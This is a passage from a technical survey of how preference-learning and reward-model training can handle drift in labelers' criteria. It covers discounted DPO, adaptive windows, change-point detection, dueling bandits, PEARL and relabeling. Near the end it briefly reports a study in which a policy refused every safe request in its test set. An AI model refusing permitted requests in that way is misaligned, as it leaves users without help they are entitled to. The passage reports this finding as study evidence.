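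The developer sets γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of features, so more drift calls for a smaller γ. Wang and colleagues use essentially the same rule for bandits. With n comparisons, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of NS-DPO is then at most of order

d × B^(1/2) × n^(−1/4)

For a fixed budget, halving this limit takes 16 times as many comparisons. Standard methods for fixed criteria need only four times as many to halve their limits, which are of order n^(−1/2).

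The proof separates a learning error, which comes from having limited and noisy data, from a tracking error, which comes from drift. These play the same roles as noise and lag in the window formula. It also relies on several assumptions besides the earlier one that the starting model's outputs vary in every direction of the feature space:

- The developer knows B in advance.
- The policy is log-linear, meaning that it scores outputs by a weighted sum of fixed features. A language model whose internal features change during training doesn't fit this description.
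- Features and parameters have limited size, and only one set of parameters describes the best policy at each step.
- Every time step has some comparisons, and their number stays between two fixed limits. A long pause in labeling or a sudden hiring spree could violate this.

Each step can contribute only so many comparisons, so n grows mainly by extending the history. Sixteen times as much data therefore means a history about 16 times as long with no more total drift than before. If criteria keep drifting at a constant rate, the total drift B grows in proportion to n, and the upper bound on regret rises as n^(1/4) instead of falling.

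The window formula shows why a longer history doesn't help in that case. With a drift of one point a week and 100 labels a week, even the best window leaves a typical error of 3.2 points, and only more labels per week would reduce it.

### Tests with a known change

Son and colleagues simulated the drift in all their experiments, so they knew which preferences counted as current. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs where the policy's implied reward was higher for the currently preferred response. This tests whether a policy can predict labels, but doesn't directly test whether people would like the text it writes.

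The simplest test used eight artificial features and 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The weights gradually made the 90° turn mentioned earlier, from one half of the features to the other, during the middle third of the steps and were otherwise fixed. The researchers tested the policies on 100 comparisons at step 101 and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

Standard DPO did worst. NS-DPO and sliding-window DPO reached similar final accuracy, but NS-DPO needed fewer training steps, even compared with a 33-step window. That window length worked best because it covered only the stable last third of the data. A 10-step window reached similar performance but trained more slowly, and longer windows that included conflicting labels did worse.

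NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 80% for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97, which correspond to effective samples of about 3 to 66 steps. The theoretical formula gives about 0.94 for this amount of drift, which is inside that range. Son and colleagues conclude that the discount is less sensitive to its setting than the window. Their comparison is indirect, because as they varied the settings, they plotted accuracy for NS-DPO but distance from the best value of the training objective for the window.

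The other tests used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In one, the researchers simulated a gradual shift in public opinion, using survey answers on global issues from people in different countries. Preferences followed answers from the United States for the first 33 steps, moved gradually toward those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and followed that country's answers for the last 33 steps. The team kept only responses whose probabilities differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries.

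NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for standard methods. The discount put about 82% of the weight on the last third of the steps, while standard DPO weighted each third about equally. Neither accuracy is high, but some of the error is probably unavoidable noise because the researchers sampled the labels from each country's answer probabilities. Moving from one country's answers to another's is also more like replacing the labelers than like the same labelers changing their minds.

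The survey test included a version of DPO that added the time step to each prompt, which in principle could let a policy learn how preferences change over time. This version did not do meaningfully better than standard DPO. One likely reason is that the policy had to predict preferences at step 101 after training only on data up to step 100, and its loss did not emphasize the most recent data.

A test of sudden change used UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and model responses. One reward model, PairRM, labeled the earlier comparisons, and another, ArmoRM, labeled the later ones. The researchers placed the change at step 51, 66 or 81 and varied the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed from 50% to 100%. Standard DPO and NS-DPO performed about equally well when that share was 70% or less. As it rose further, standard DPO increasingly failed to learn the current preferences,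 while NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy.

That threshold matters because real changes in criteria may reverse far fewer verdicts, especially in data like HelpSteer, where few pairs involve a conflict between qualities. A developer who tested NS-DPO on such data might see little improvement in overall accuracy, even if the method corrected the exchange rate between qualities.

The conditions in the UltraFeedback tests also suited γ = 0.95. Even with the latest change point, 20 steps of new labels followed the change, which reduced the old labels' share of the weight to about 35%. If the change had come ten steps before the end, old labels would have kept about 60%. When labels are consistent and every verdict reverses, a policy needs more than half of the weight on new labels to learn the right ranking. At this γ, that takes at least 14 steps, or more than three months if each step is a week.

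Accuracy doesn't reveal all of the remaining bias either. In the headache example with a change after step 90, γ = 0.95 gives A an estimated win rate of 48%, while the true rate is 27%. A policy that learned this estimate would count as correct because it ranks B above A, but it would understate how much present labelers care about caution and could choose wrongly in pairs where A is slightly more helpful.

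The test that most resembles a shift between helpfulness and caution used prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data set. ArmoRM scored the responses separately for helpfulness and safety. Labels followed the helpfulness score before the change and the safety score after it. NS-DPO beat the standard methods, and its lead was larger when the change came later. Across the tests of sudden change, the lead was as large as 20 percentage points when the change came late and reversed most of the labels.

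The researchers gave NS-DPO an important advantage here by calculating γ from the known change point, t_cp:

γ = 1 − log(100)/(100 − t_cp)

The formula gives a discount of about 0.91 for a change at step 51 and about 0.76 for one at step 81. In both cases, comparisons from before the change have less than 1% of the weight of the newest ones, so the discount works almost like a restart on the date of the change. The formula requires that date, though, and a developer who knew it could simply restart. The result shows that a well-chosen discount can remove stale labels, but not that a developer could find one in practice.

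The researchers also tested a gradual change, in which labels followed the helpfulness score for the first third of the steps, a mixture with a growing share of safety for the second third, and safety alone for the last third. NS-DPO's accuracy was more than 10 points higher than standard DPO's. It depended on γ, but both values they tried beat standard DPO.

A switch from helpfulness alone to safety alone is probably more extreme than most real changes. It turns the weights by 90°, compared with 37° in the headache example.

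### The cost of discounting when nothing has changed

Son and colleagues found that discounting older data did not reduce performance when preferences stayed the same. On UltraFeedback labels from a single reward model, the training curves of NS-DPO and standard DPO matched. Son and colleagues recommend NS-DPO even when a developer doesn't know whether preferences have drifted.

That result probably depends on the amount of data. With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 steps, the effective sample is about 3,900 comparisons. For a simple average, this would raise the standard error by about 60%. The policies may have had enough data that this didn't matter. The test set also had only 500 pairs, so each measured accuracy had a standard error of about two percentage points, and a small drop in accuracy would have been hard to detect. Discounting is riskier for a developer with only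 a few hundred comparisons of an important kind.

A discount reduces the weight of all old pairs of the same age equally. This includes dominance pairs, where one option is better on every criterion, and tradeoff pairs, where each option is better on some criteria. But the labels on dominance pairs rarely become outdated. Other methods discount only the criteria that have changed.

The rule also ignores why labels changed. Son and colleagues' example of drift is the question of how good language models are at math, which had a very different answer in 2025 than in 2020. Following the newer labels is right in that case, but NS-DPO would give recent labels from exhausted labelers just as much weight.

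Son and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats present preferences as the most important, and compare this to the privileged reward that Carroll and colleagues describe. They also suggest targeting a different date by discounting comparisons more the further they are from it, whether before or after. If fatigue had distorted the last month of labels, a developer could center the weights on the month before. The distorted labels would still have considerable weight because they are close to that date, so it would be better to remove them first.

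## Adapting the window when the rate of change is unknown

The best length for a fixed window depends on how fast labelers' criteria drift, which developers rarely know in advance. Adaptive methods instead use the labels themselves to set the length.

### Growing the window until the labels disagree

Suppose labelers judge 100 pairs a week like A and B in the headache example, and the developer wants to know A's present win rate. An adaptive window works like this:

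1. Compare A's win rate in the latest week with its rate in the week before.
2. If the two rates agree within sampling error, merge the two weeks and compare them with the two weeks before that.
3. Keep doubling until the newer and older halves disagree or the archive runs out.
4. If they disagree, keep the newer half and drop everything older.

With n labels in each half, the 95% margin for the difference between the two rates is at most about 139/√n percentage points. The table shows three invented cases, with differences in percentage points:

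| Weeks compared | Margin | Sudden fall four weeks ago | No change, one odd week | Drift of 0.36 points a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 13.9 | 3 | 15 (stop) | 0.4 |
| 2 and 2 | 9.8 | 1 | | 0.7 |
| 4 and 4 | 6.9 | 35 (stop) | | 1.4 |
| 8 and 8 | 4.9 | | | 2.9 |
| 16 and 16 | 3.5 | | | 5.8 (stop) |
| **Window kept** | | **4 weeks** | **1 week** | **16 weeks** |

In the first case, A's win rate fell from 62% to 27%, and the method finds exactly the right window.

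The second case is a false alarm. A's true rate was 62% throughout, but A happened to win 52% of the latest week's comparisons and 67% of the previous week's. The developer throws away months of good labels and keeps the week that caused the alarm, so the new estimate is 10 points too low. Such alarms are common at this margin. If each of the five comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will occur in about 23% of checks.

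In the third case, a slow drift goes undetected. Over eight weeks the drift is smaller than the sampling error, so the window grows to 16 weeks, although the best fixed window for this drift is about 7 weeks. Not knowing the rate raises the typical error modestly, from 2.3 points to 3.1.

Reducing false alarms makes slow drift harder to detect. To have at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year of weekly checks, the developer needs margins almost twice as wide. The checks would still detect a fall of 35 points within a week or so. But they would usually miss the slow drift until the window had grown to 32 weeks, and the typical error would rise to 5.8 points.

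### What the algorithms guarantee

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, the best-known method of this kind. ADWIN tries many ways of splitting the current window into an older and a newer part, and drops the older part when the averages of the two parts differ too much. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes.

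The doubling procedure above follows *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, by Mazzetto and Upfal. Their algorithm compares the latest r observations with the latest 2r and never tries to estimate the drift. If the two sets agree closely enough, doubling the window can't make the guaranteed error worse. If they disagree, the data must have changed somewhere in the latest 2r observations, so longer windows are risky too. With high probability, the resulting error is at most a constant times

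the smallest value, over all r, of (C/√r + the largest difference between the present and any time in the last r steps)

Here C depends on the complexity of the quantity being estimated. The algorithm does almost as well as one given the drift in advance, apart from a logarithmic term that grows very slowly. If nothing has changed, that term is nearly all the error added by allowing for a change.

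The constants matter in practice, though. With the proof's constants and 95% confidence, the algorithm would need about 12,000 labels from after the change to detect A's fall from 62% to 27%. The proof has to cover every possible pattern of drift, so its threshold is very conservative. A developer can set a more useful one by shuffling the dates of old labels many times and running the detector on each shuffled archive. Shuffling removes any real drift, so every alarm is false, and the developer can pick the smallest threshold that gives an acceptable number of false alarms. If labels from the same session resemble each other, the developer should shuffle whole sessions.

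The threshold can also depend on the data. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* estimates the sampling error from the observations instead of assuming the worst case. This helps with lopsided pairs, because when A wins 90% of the time, the variance of a label is 0.09, compared with 0.25 in the worst case.

The doubling algorithm would be difficult to apply to a whole reward model. The theory requires finding the largest disagreement between two windows over every model the developer might fit, which is a hard search problem for a neural network. It is more practical to choose the window by monitoring a few numbers, such as the win rates on anchor items, and then use that window to select training data.

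### Dating a change in an archive

A developer with a complete archive can also look for change points afterwards, which is easier because there are labels on both sides of each change. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, do this for the Bradley–Terry model. Their method divides the archive into periods, fits separate scores to each, and chooses the division that minimizes

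total prediction loss + γ × number of periods

The loss is the same sum of −log probabilities that developers use to fit a reward model. Splitting the archive never increases the loss, because separate scores fit at least as well as shared ones. The penalty γ discourages splits that only fit noise.

Suppose the archive has 400 labels from before A's fall and 400 from after it. Splitting at the right date reduces the loss by about 52, so the method would detect the change with any penalty below that. If A's win rate had fallen only from 62% to 57%, splitting would reduce the loss by about 1, and the method would reject the split under a reasonable penalty.

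The method provably finds the right number of changes if they are large enough and far enough apart. The number of comparisons needed between changes grows with the square of the number of items and the inverse square of the size of the change, so detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many. When there is no change, the method reports none with high probability.

Language model data don't fit the theorem well, because there are a very large number of outputs and each normally appears in only one or two comparisons. A developer could fit weights on a few qualities in each period instead of a score for every output, but the guarantee doesn't cover that method. The developer also has to choose γ, because its theoretical value depends on an unspecified constant and the unknown number of changes.

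### Dueling bandits and dynamic regret

Other theorists have studied learners that choose their own comparisons. In a dueling bandit problem, the learner picks two of K options in each round and sees only which one wins. The probability that option a beats option b in round t, P_t(a, b), may change over time. The usual benchmark is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats each of the others more than half the time. The loss in a round is

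½ × [P_t(winner, a) + P_t(winner, b) − 1]

If the Condorcet winner would beat each of the two chosen options 73% of the time, the loss is 0.23. The loss is zero if the learner chooses the winner as both options.

Dynamic regret is a learner's total loss relative to the best option in each round. Static regret uses a single benchmark for all rounds, so it can hide a failure to adapt. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, give an example in which one option always wins in the first half of the rounds and the other in the second half. A learner that never switches has almost no static regret, even though it is wrong half the time.

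Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, proved two limits on dynamic regret over T rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, they are

√(SKT) for S changes in preferences, and V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) for total variation V

Total variation is similar to the variation budget for NS-DPO, but it sums the largest change in any win probability between consecutive rounds. A's fall from 62% to 27% adds about 0.35. Saha and Gupta also proved that no algorithm can improve on these rates in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

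Dividing the rates by T gives a rough estimate of how much data is needed. For sudden changes, the average loss per comparison is √(SK/T), so for a given number of options it depends on the number of comparisons per change. With 10 options and 1,000 comparisons per change, the formula gives 0.1. With 100 comparisons per change it gives 0.32, which is not much better than the largest possible loss of 0.5. The formula leaves out constants, so the ratios between these figures are more reliable than the figures themselves. Halving the average loss takes four times as many comparisons if the number of changes is fixed, and eight times as many if the total variation is fixed. As with NS-DPO, a longer history doesn't help if changes keep coming at a steady rate.

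Their algorithm runs two copies of a bandit learner against each other. Each copy gives more weight to options that win. After every round, each option also receives a small share of the total weight, so an option that used to lose can recover quickly after a change. But the algorithm needs S or V to set its learning rate. Without S, the limit grows in proportion to S instead of √S, which makes it four times as large for 16 changes.

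In simulations with 10 options, 10 periods and up to a million rounds, the algorithm did only slightly better than two methods that lack this guarantee. The worst-case limits may therefore be little help in predicting which method works best on ordinary data.

### Adapting without knowing the number of changes

ANACONDA does not require knowing S. It keeps a set of good options and compares random pairs from it. It eliminates an option when another has beaten it by a large enough total margin over any stretch of rounds. If the set becomes empty, ANACONDA discards what it has learned and starts again with all K options.

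If the learner only eliminated options, a discarded option could become the best one without the learner ever detecting it. ANACONDA therefore schedules replays, which are periods of random length that bring back all the options. A replay of m rounds starts s rounds after the last restart with probability 1/√(ms). After 900 rounds, for example, a 4-round replay has a 1 in 60 chance of starting, and a 64-round replay has a 1 in 240 chance. Short replays try discarded options for only a few rounds, which can be enough to detect large changes, but small changes take longer replays to detect.

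The regret is at most about K√(ST), where S now counts only changes of the Condorcet winner. If two poor options keep switching rank while the best one stays the same, S is zero. Similarly, if labelers reverse their preference between two outputs that the policy would never produce, that is no reason to discard an archive of preference data.

Even a change of winner may be harmless if the old winner is still nearly as good. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, therefore count only significant shifts. A shift is significant once each of the K options, including the old winner, has built up a loss of at least √(K × n) over some stretch of n rounds. With three options and a stretch of 300 rounds, the threshold is a total loss of 30, or an average of 0.1 per round.

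Whether a learner can adapt to significant shifts depends on how preferences fit together. Call an option's win rate minus 50% its margin, and suppose a beats b and b beats c. There are two common conditions:

- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** a's margin over c is at least as large as each of the other two margins.
- **Stochastic triangle inequality:** a's margin over c is no larger than the sum of the other two.

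If both conditions hold in every round, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves a regret rate of √(KLT), where L is the unknown number of significant shifts. If only one of them holds, no algorithm can guarantee that rate.

Their proof for one of the cases uses three options and a coin toss in each round. On heads, option 1 always beats option 3 and barely beats option 2. On tails, options 1 and 3 swap roles. Option 2 is therefore always nearly as good as the winner, and there are no significant shifts. But over many tosses, each option in a pair wins half the time, so the learner can't tell which option is safe. Any algorithm loses at least 0.125 per round on average in some version of this problem.

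This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the winner changes about every other round and labelers' criteria wouldn't normally change that fast. The Bradley–Terry formula also satisfies both conditions. If a leads b by one point and b leads c by one point, the margins are 23 percentage points for each of those pairs and 38 for a over c, which lies between 23 and their sum, 46. But real labels may not satisfy the conditions. In Xing's example of uneven attention, the best output beats the worst one by less than the middle one does, which violates strong stochastic transitivity.

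A developer who doubts these conditions can instead use the Borda winner as the benchmark. This is the option with the highest win rate against a randomly chosen opponent, and it exists even when preferences form a cycle. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) gives an adaptive algorithm for this benchmark, but the algorithm needs more data. With 10 options and 1,000 comparisons per shift, the average loss is about 0.22 instead of 0.1.

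| Source | Must know the amount of change? | Condition on preferences | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gupta | Yes | A Condorcet winner exists | √(SKT), counting all changes |
| Kleine Buening and Saha | No | A Condorcet winner exists | K√(ST), counting changes of winner |
| Suk and Agarwal, 2023 | No | Both margin conditions hold | √(KLT), counting significant shifts |
| Suk and Agarwal, 2024 | No | None | L^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) against the Borda winner, counting significant shifts |

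### What carries over to language models

A bandit learner picks every comparison and gets the answer immediately, while a training team works with batches, delays and a fixed archive. If three weeks pass between labeling and training, and A's win rate drifts by one point a week, the estimate falls another three points out of date, which no choice of window can fix. Saha and Gupta leave delayed feedback to future work.

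These rates also grow with K, the number of options. A language model can produce a practically unlimited number of outputs, so the rates make sense only if the developer sorts outputs into a few kinds, such as refusals, cautious overviews and full answers.

Regret is the wrong measure for a training team, which cares about the quality of the final policy. Regret counts every poor option the learner tries, which is reasonable when users see the results. But a paid labeler loses nothing by comparing two mediocre outputs, and the comparison may be informative. The team can therefore explore more than a bandit algorithm would.

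The idea behind replays does carry over. Once a policy stops producing cautious overviews, new batches contain few comparisons that could show labelers have come to prefer them, so the developer has to add such outputs deliberately. *PREFER* (2026), a paper on personalized summaries of product reviews, provides some evidence from a simulation in which a user's interest moved gradually from one aspect of a product to another. Two versions of the system followed the shift with a lag, but the one that chose its material partly at random recovered better.

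A training team should also run its detector on anchor items that labelers judge repeatedly, because the win rates of new outputs shift whenever the policy changes. A fixed archive alone can't provide these repeated judgments.

### Recent work on reward models and AI judges

Research from 2025 and 2026 applies parts of this theory to AI judges and preference learning, but none of the studies described here tests an adaptive window on a real change in labelers' criteria.

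The closest to everyday practice comes from Netflix, where an AI judge checks short explanations of why the service recommends a title. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a weekly check on about 300 explanations, each rated by at least three people. The majority rating serves as the correct answer. The system raises an alert if

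judge's score < average rater's score − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores

The threshold adapts to the difficulty of each sample because people disagree more about hard cases. After an alert, the judge's instructions are retuned, and a person reviews the new version before it goes live. The judge never triggered an alert during a five-week test with tens of millions of users, which is reassuring about the judge but means the response to drift has not been tested in live use.

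This rule could miss a change in criteria if raters adopt it at different times. Suppose three raters agree with the majority 95%, 94% and 93% of the time, so the threshold is 92% and a judge at 90% triggers an alert. If one rater's criteria shift and the scores become 95%, 93% and 85%, the threshold falls to about 80% and the same judge passes. In weekly reviews, the Netflix team also found recurring problems that didn't show up in the scores, such as explanations that met every criterion but read oddly. Experts then revised the guidelines for the raters and the judge.

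Labelers can change suddenly or gradually, so a detector has to handle both. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records from 2,571 people who each labeled 200 images. One person was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply, while two others changed more gradually. These are changes in accuracy on questions with known answers, not in criteria. But they show why it helps to monitor labelers individually, because the average accuracy of 94.9% doesn't reveal any of them.

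Some methods adjust old data instead of dropping them. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the current trend and moves old rewards along it:

corrected reward = old reward + age × estimated drift per step

If A's win rate falls by one point a week, the method adjusts a 62% rate from ten weeks ago to 52%. It also gives older observations less weight, because any error in the estimated drift adds up over time. An error of half a point a week would put the ten-week-old figure off by five points. The method estimates the trend from a rolling window, so the developer must still choose a window length. It adjusts numerical rewards, so for preference data it would suit win rates or scores better than single comparisons.

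*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) adds an age-based weight and an adaptive temperature to DPO, and uses dynamic regret to justify them. It deals with users whose intentions change during a conversation, a much shorter timescale than months of labeling. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy use prediction errors to decide what to forget.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that, without retraining, a reward model can't in general infer criteria absent from its training from fresh comparisons that record only which output won. This holds even with unlimited data. Adding the time each person took to choose makes the inference possible in theory, so developers have a reason to record response times along with the labels.

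## Keeping the parts of older data that still hold

Windows, discounts and restarts all base how much an old comparison counts on its age. Age is a poor guide when only some of the labelers' criteria have changed. In the headache example, only the weight on caution changes, so an old comparison between two equally cautious answers is as good as a new one.

Discarding old comparisons that still hold makes estimates less precise. Suppose a developer has 450 old comparisons and 50 new ones, and in each, one output is a point more helpful than the other and just as cautious. With all 500, the developer can estimate the weight on helpfulness with a standard error of about 0.10. Using only the 50 new ones raises the standard error to 0.32 and removes no bias, because that weight never changed.

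### Forgetting only where predictions fail

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy designed PEARL for a system that picks which of several language model responses to show a user. The system receives a user rating only for the response it shows. It can always pick the response with the highest predicted rating (greedy selection), or sometimes try one whose rating is less certain.

A small neural network turns each combination of user and response into 128 features, written as a vector g, and predicts the rating from them. A matrix A records how much data the system has seen in each direction of the feature space:

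A = λI + Σ g gᵀ

uncertainty of a prediction: σ = √(gᵀ A⁻¹ g)

Here I is the identity matrix, and the constant λ sets the uncertainty before any data arrive. The full matrix resembles the Fisher information matrix without the factor p(1 − p). Because each observation adds a term g gᵀ, the confidence it represents can only grow, even when the latest ratings contradict the predictions.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy give the example of a user who cares about verbosity and formality. The user starts to want short answers instead of long ones but likes formal language as much as before. A discount would raise the uncertainty about both features, and the system would have to relearn the user's taste for formality. PEARL instead does the following after each rating:

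1. It adds the observation to the matrix as usual.
2. It compares the prediction error with the user's recent average error. If the error is larger and the average is above 0.05, it restores some uncertainty along the features of the response that the user just rated: A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + 0.01 × error² × g gᵀ.
3. It caps the uncertainty, so that no direction becomes more uncertain than it was before any data.
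4. It updates the user's average error to 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error.

Suppose λ is 1 and the system has 99 observations each of verbosity and formality, so its uncertainty σ is 0.10 for each. The average prediction error for the user is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The user then rates a long answer 0.6 below the prediction. This one rating raises the average error to 0.45 and the uncertainty about verbosity to 0.12, while the uncertainty about formality stays at 0.10.

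For its next choice, the system picks the response with the highest value of

predicted rating + 4 × user's average error × σ

The bonus for trying a response that differs in verbosity rises from 0.04 to 0.21. The bonus for formality also rises, to 0.18, because the average error multiplies every bonus for that user. At first, therefore, the system mostly just explores more in general, and it takes further surprises to separate the two features. As predictions improve, the average error falls and the system returns to nearly greedy selection.

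The system restores uncertainty about a response's features, which may not match the labelers' criteria. If a disappointing answer was both long and formal, the system becomes less certain about that combination, including its formality. It needs varied responses to work out which preference has changed.

Selective forgetting should be most useful when few features change. If s of d features have changed and the uncertainty is about equal across all of them, a discount has to add d/s times as much total uncertainty as selective forgetting to have the same effect on the changed features. With 5 changed features out of 128, that is about 25 times as much.

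### Testing PEARL with inverted ratings

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL on PRISM, in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. They kept the 5,011 interactions that had four candidate responses with clearly different ratings. After training the network on half of each user's data, they simulated drift by inverting the ratings of some users, so that each user's favorite response became the least liked. They then replayed the interactions ten times and averaged the results over 20 runs. With half of the users inverted, the methods earned these average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1:

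| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always picking the best response | 0.875 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Restarting the matrix when errors are high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without restored uncertainty | 0.616 |
| Discounting the matrix, factor 0.999 | 0.614 |
| Greedy selection | 0.601 |
| Discounting the matrix, factor 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| No learning after the change | 0.541 |

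PEARL beat greedy selection by 4.0 points (a point is 0.01) and beat windows and discounts by 3 to 10 points. The best competing neural bandit was PEARL without the step that restores uncertainty, and adding that step raised the score by 2.5 points. With only a quarter of users inverted, the step added 0.2 points. Checking for surprise made little difference, since a version that restored uncertainty after every rating scored 0.637. When no ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and greedy selection 0.684, a difference that was not statistically significant.

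In a test of gradual drift, the ratings of three-quarters of the users moved toward their inverted values over the first three passes and then stayed there. Greedy selection was ahead through the third pass, but PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead of it. PEARL finished only 0.2 points ahead of the version without restored uncertainty.

These tests don't cover the verbosity and formality case. Inverting all of a user's ratings means someone who liked accurate, formal and long answers now dislikes all three qualities. The drift was partial only because some users didn't change. A better test would reverse the weight on one quality and keep the others the same.

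The repetition also makes PEARL look better than it would with real users, who wouldn't rate the same responses ten times. After a single pass with half of the users inverted, PEARL led greedy selection by 0.4 points, which was not significant. With a quarter inverted, greedy selection led by 1.3 points.

PEARL also relies on a window. Its network retrains on at most the latest 2,000 ratings, so selective forgetting applies only to the system's confidence. PEARL selects among finished responses and leaves the language models unchanged, so the results don't show that it would improve a policy trained on comparisons. A training team could still use the matrix update to decide which old conclusions to question, but the team would have to adapt the error tracker to comparisons, which lack numerical ratings. A tired labeler's odd answers would also look as surprising as a real change of criteria.

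### Scoring each quality separately

An ordinary reward model gives each output a single score, which combines the labelers' criteria using fixed weights. If the model has learned to compute helpfulness + 0.5 × caution, an output that scores 3.5 could have 3 points of helpfulness and 1 of caution, or 2.5 and 2. Once the weight on caution rises to 2, the first output should score 5 and the second 6.5, but nobody can calculate these new scores from the old score alone.

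A developer can avoid this by training one scorer for helpfulness and another for caution on all the data, old and new. Only the two weights then have to come from recent tradeoff pairs. Suppose present labelers choose A in 27% of pairs with the difference (+1, −1) and in 73% of pairs with the difference (+3, −1). The Bradley–Terry formula converts these win rates into leads of −1 and +1 points:

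w_helpfulness − w_caution = −1

3 × w_helpfulness − w_caution = 1

The solution is a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 2 on caution. The developer can use these weights to rescore the whole archive. For example, they imply that A would win only 1% of pairs with the difference (+1, −3), even if nobody has judged such a pair since the change.

However, the scorers need labels for each quality, and an archive of bare comparisons doesn't have them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that separate judgments of each criterion are enough to work out which of two responses is better overall, but an overall verdict doesn't show which criteria a response met.

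Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, trained a reward model whose features are the same for everyone and whose weights differ from person to person. To adapt it to someone new, they froze the features and refitted only the weights. After a change in criteria, a developer could treat present labelers as the new person, keeping the features learned from differences between earlier labelers and refitting the weights to new labels.

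They tested this with simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model had to discover useful features from the comparisons alone. It adapted well to 500 new people when given 30 comparisons from each, and with 10 from each it predicted about 70% of their choices.

Refitting worked only because training had kept each labeler's comparisons separate. When the researchers refitted the final layer of a model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons, it did no better than a model that hadn't been adapted. This is another reason to store a labeler code with each comparison.

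A large archive from a few people may still be inadequate. Barreto and colleagues proved an upper bound on prediction error that shrinks to zero as the number of labelers grows, but not as each labeler makes more comparisons. If every past labeler gave caution the same weight, the model would be unlikely to learn a separate feature for it. The method also has not been tested on people whose criteria change over time. In a further experiment, which used existing reward models in place of people, its advantage was less consistent, although it matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

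Refitting weights can't add a quality that has no scorer. It also can't reproduce a rule that isn't a weighted sum, such as OpenAI's rule that multiplies helpfulness by safety. For a rule like that, the developer can keep the scorers and replace the formula that combines them.

### Relabeling old pairs

Relabeling keeps the old prompts and outputs but replaces the preference labels. It makes most sense when the developer knows which pairs a change in criteria affects, such as those in which labelers preferred a bare refusal to a safe overview.

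The people who relabel need to agree on the new criteria. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual preparation. Several people label the same documents, and the team measures their agreement and revises the guidelines to resolve ambiguities. New labelers practice on a small set with known answers. After the criteria change, the team has to rewrite those answers before using the set again.

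Models can label data more cheaply than people. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), models labeled preference pairs using up to eight labeled examples and nearly the same guidelines as the human labelers. But guidelines that work for people may not work for a model. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), rewriting the guidelines for a model raised its score on a text-labeling task from 0.36 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect.

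Models do better at choosing between two responses. *TaP* (2025) compared human and model verdicts on 300 prompts and found that they agreed roughly 80% to 90% of the time. The models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, more often than people did. The models may therefore share mistakes, so a second model is a weak check on the first.

The direction of a model's mistakes can matter more than their number. In the following example, the present exchange rate is 2, and the last column shows the rate that a developer would infer from each set of labels:

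| Who relabels | A wins, difference (+1, −1) | A wins, difference (+3, −1) | Inferred exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present labelers | 27% | 73% | 2 |
| Model that reverses 20% of verdicts at random | 36% | 64% | 2 |
| Model that picks A in 20% of the cases where people pick B | 42% | 78% | 1.4 |

The third labeler mislabels only 15% of the first kind of pair and 5% of the second, so it looks more accurate than the one that errs at random. But all its mistakes favor helpfulness, which distorts the exchange rate. A developer should have people relabel a random sample and check which way the disagreements go.

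Some pairs depend too much on context for a model to label reliably. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when chatbots should apply a user's stated preferences, found that models labeled such cases inconsistently, so it used three people per case and kept only unanimous verdicts. Requiring unanimity produces a clean test set, but it would remove many close tradeoff pairs from a preference archive.

Relabeling old outputs also can't make up for missing ones. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a gap in comparisons that OpenAI collected. For most of the safe requests, labelers had produced no example of a bad refusal. The reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers, and the resulting policy refused every safe request in the test set, although the safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons. The team had to insert refusals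 into the data by hand.

### Writing the criteria as text

A reward model can take the labeling criteria as part of its input. When the criteria change, the developer edits that text, and the old comparisons still teach the model how to judge under whatever criteria it receives. This only works if the developer has a record of the criteria that applied when each old comparison was made.

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the judgment into choosing a context, such as "explain like I'm five", and comparing two responses under it. They proved that

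total error ≤ error in judging under the right context + error from using the wrong context

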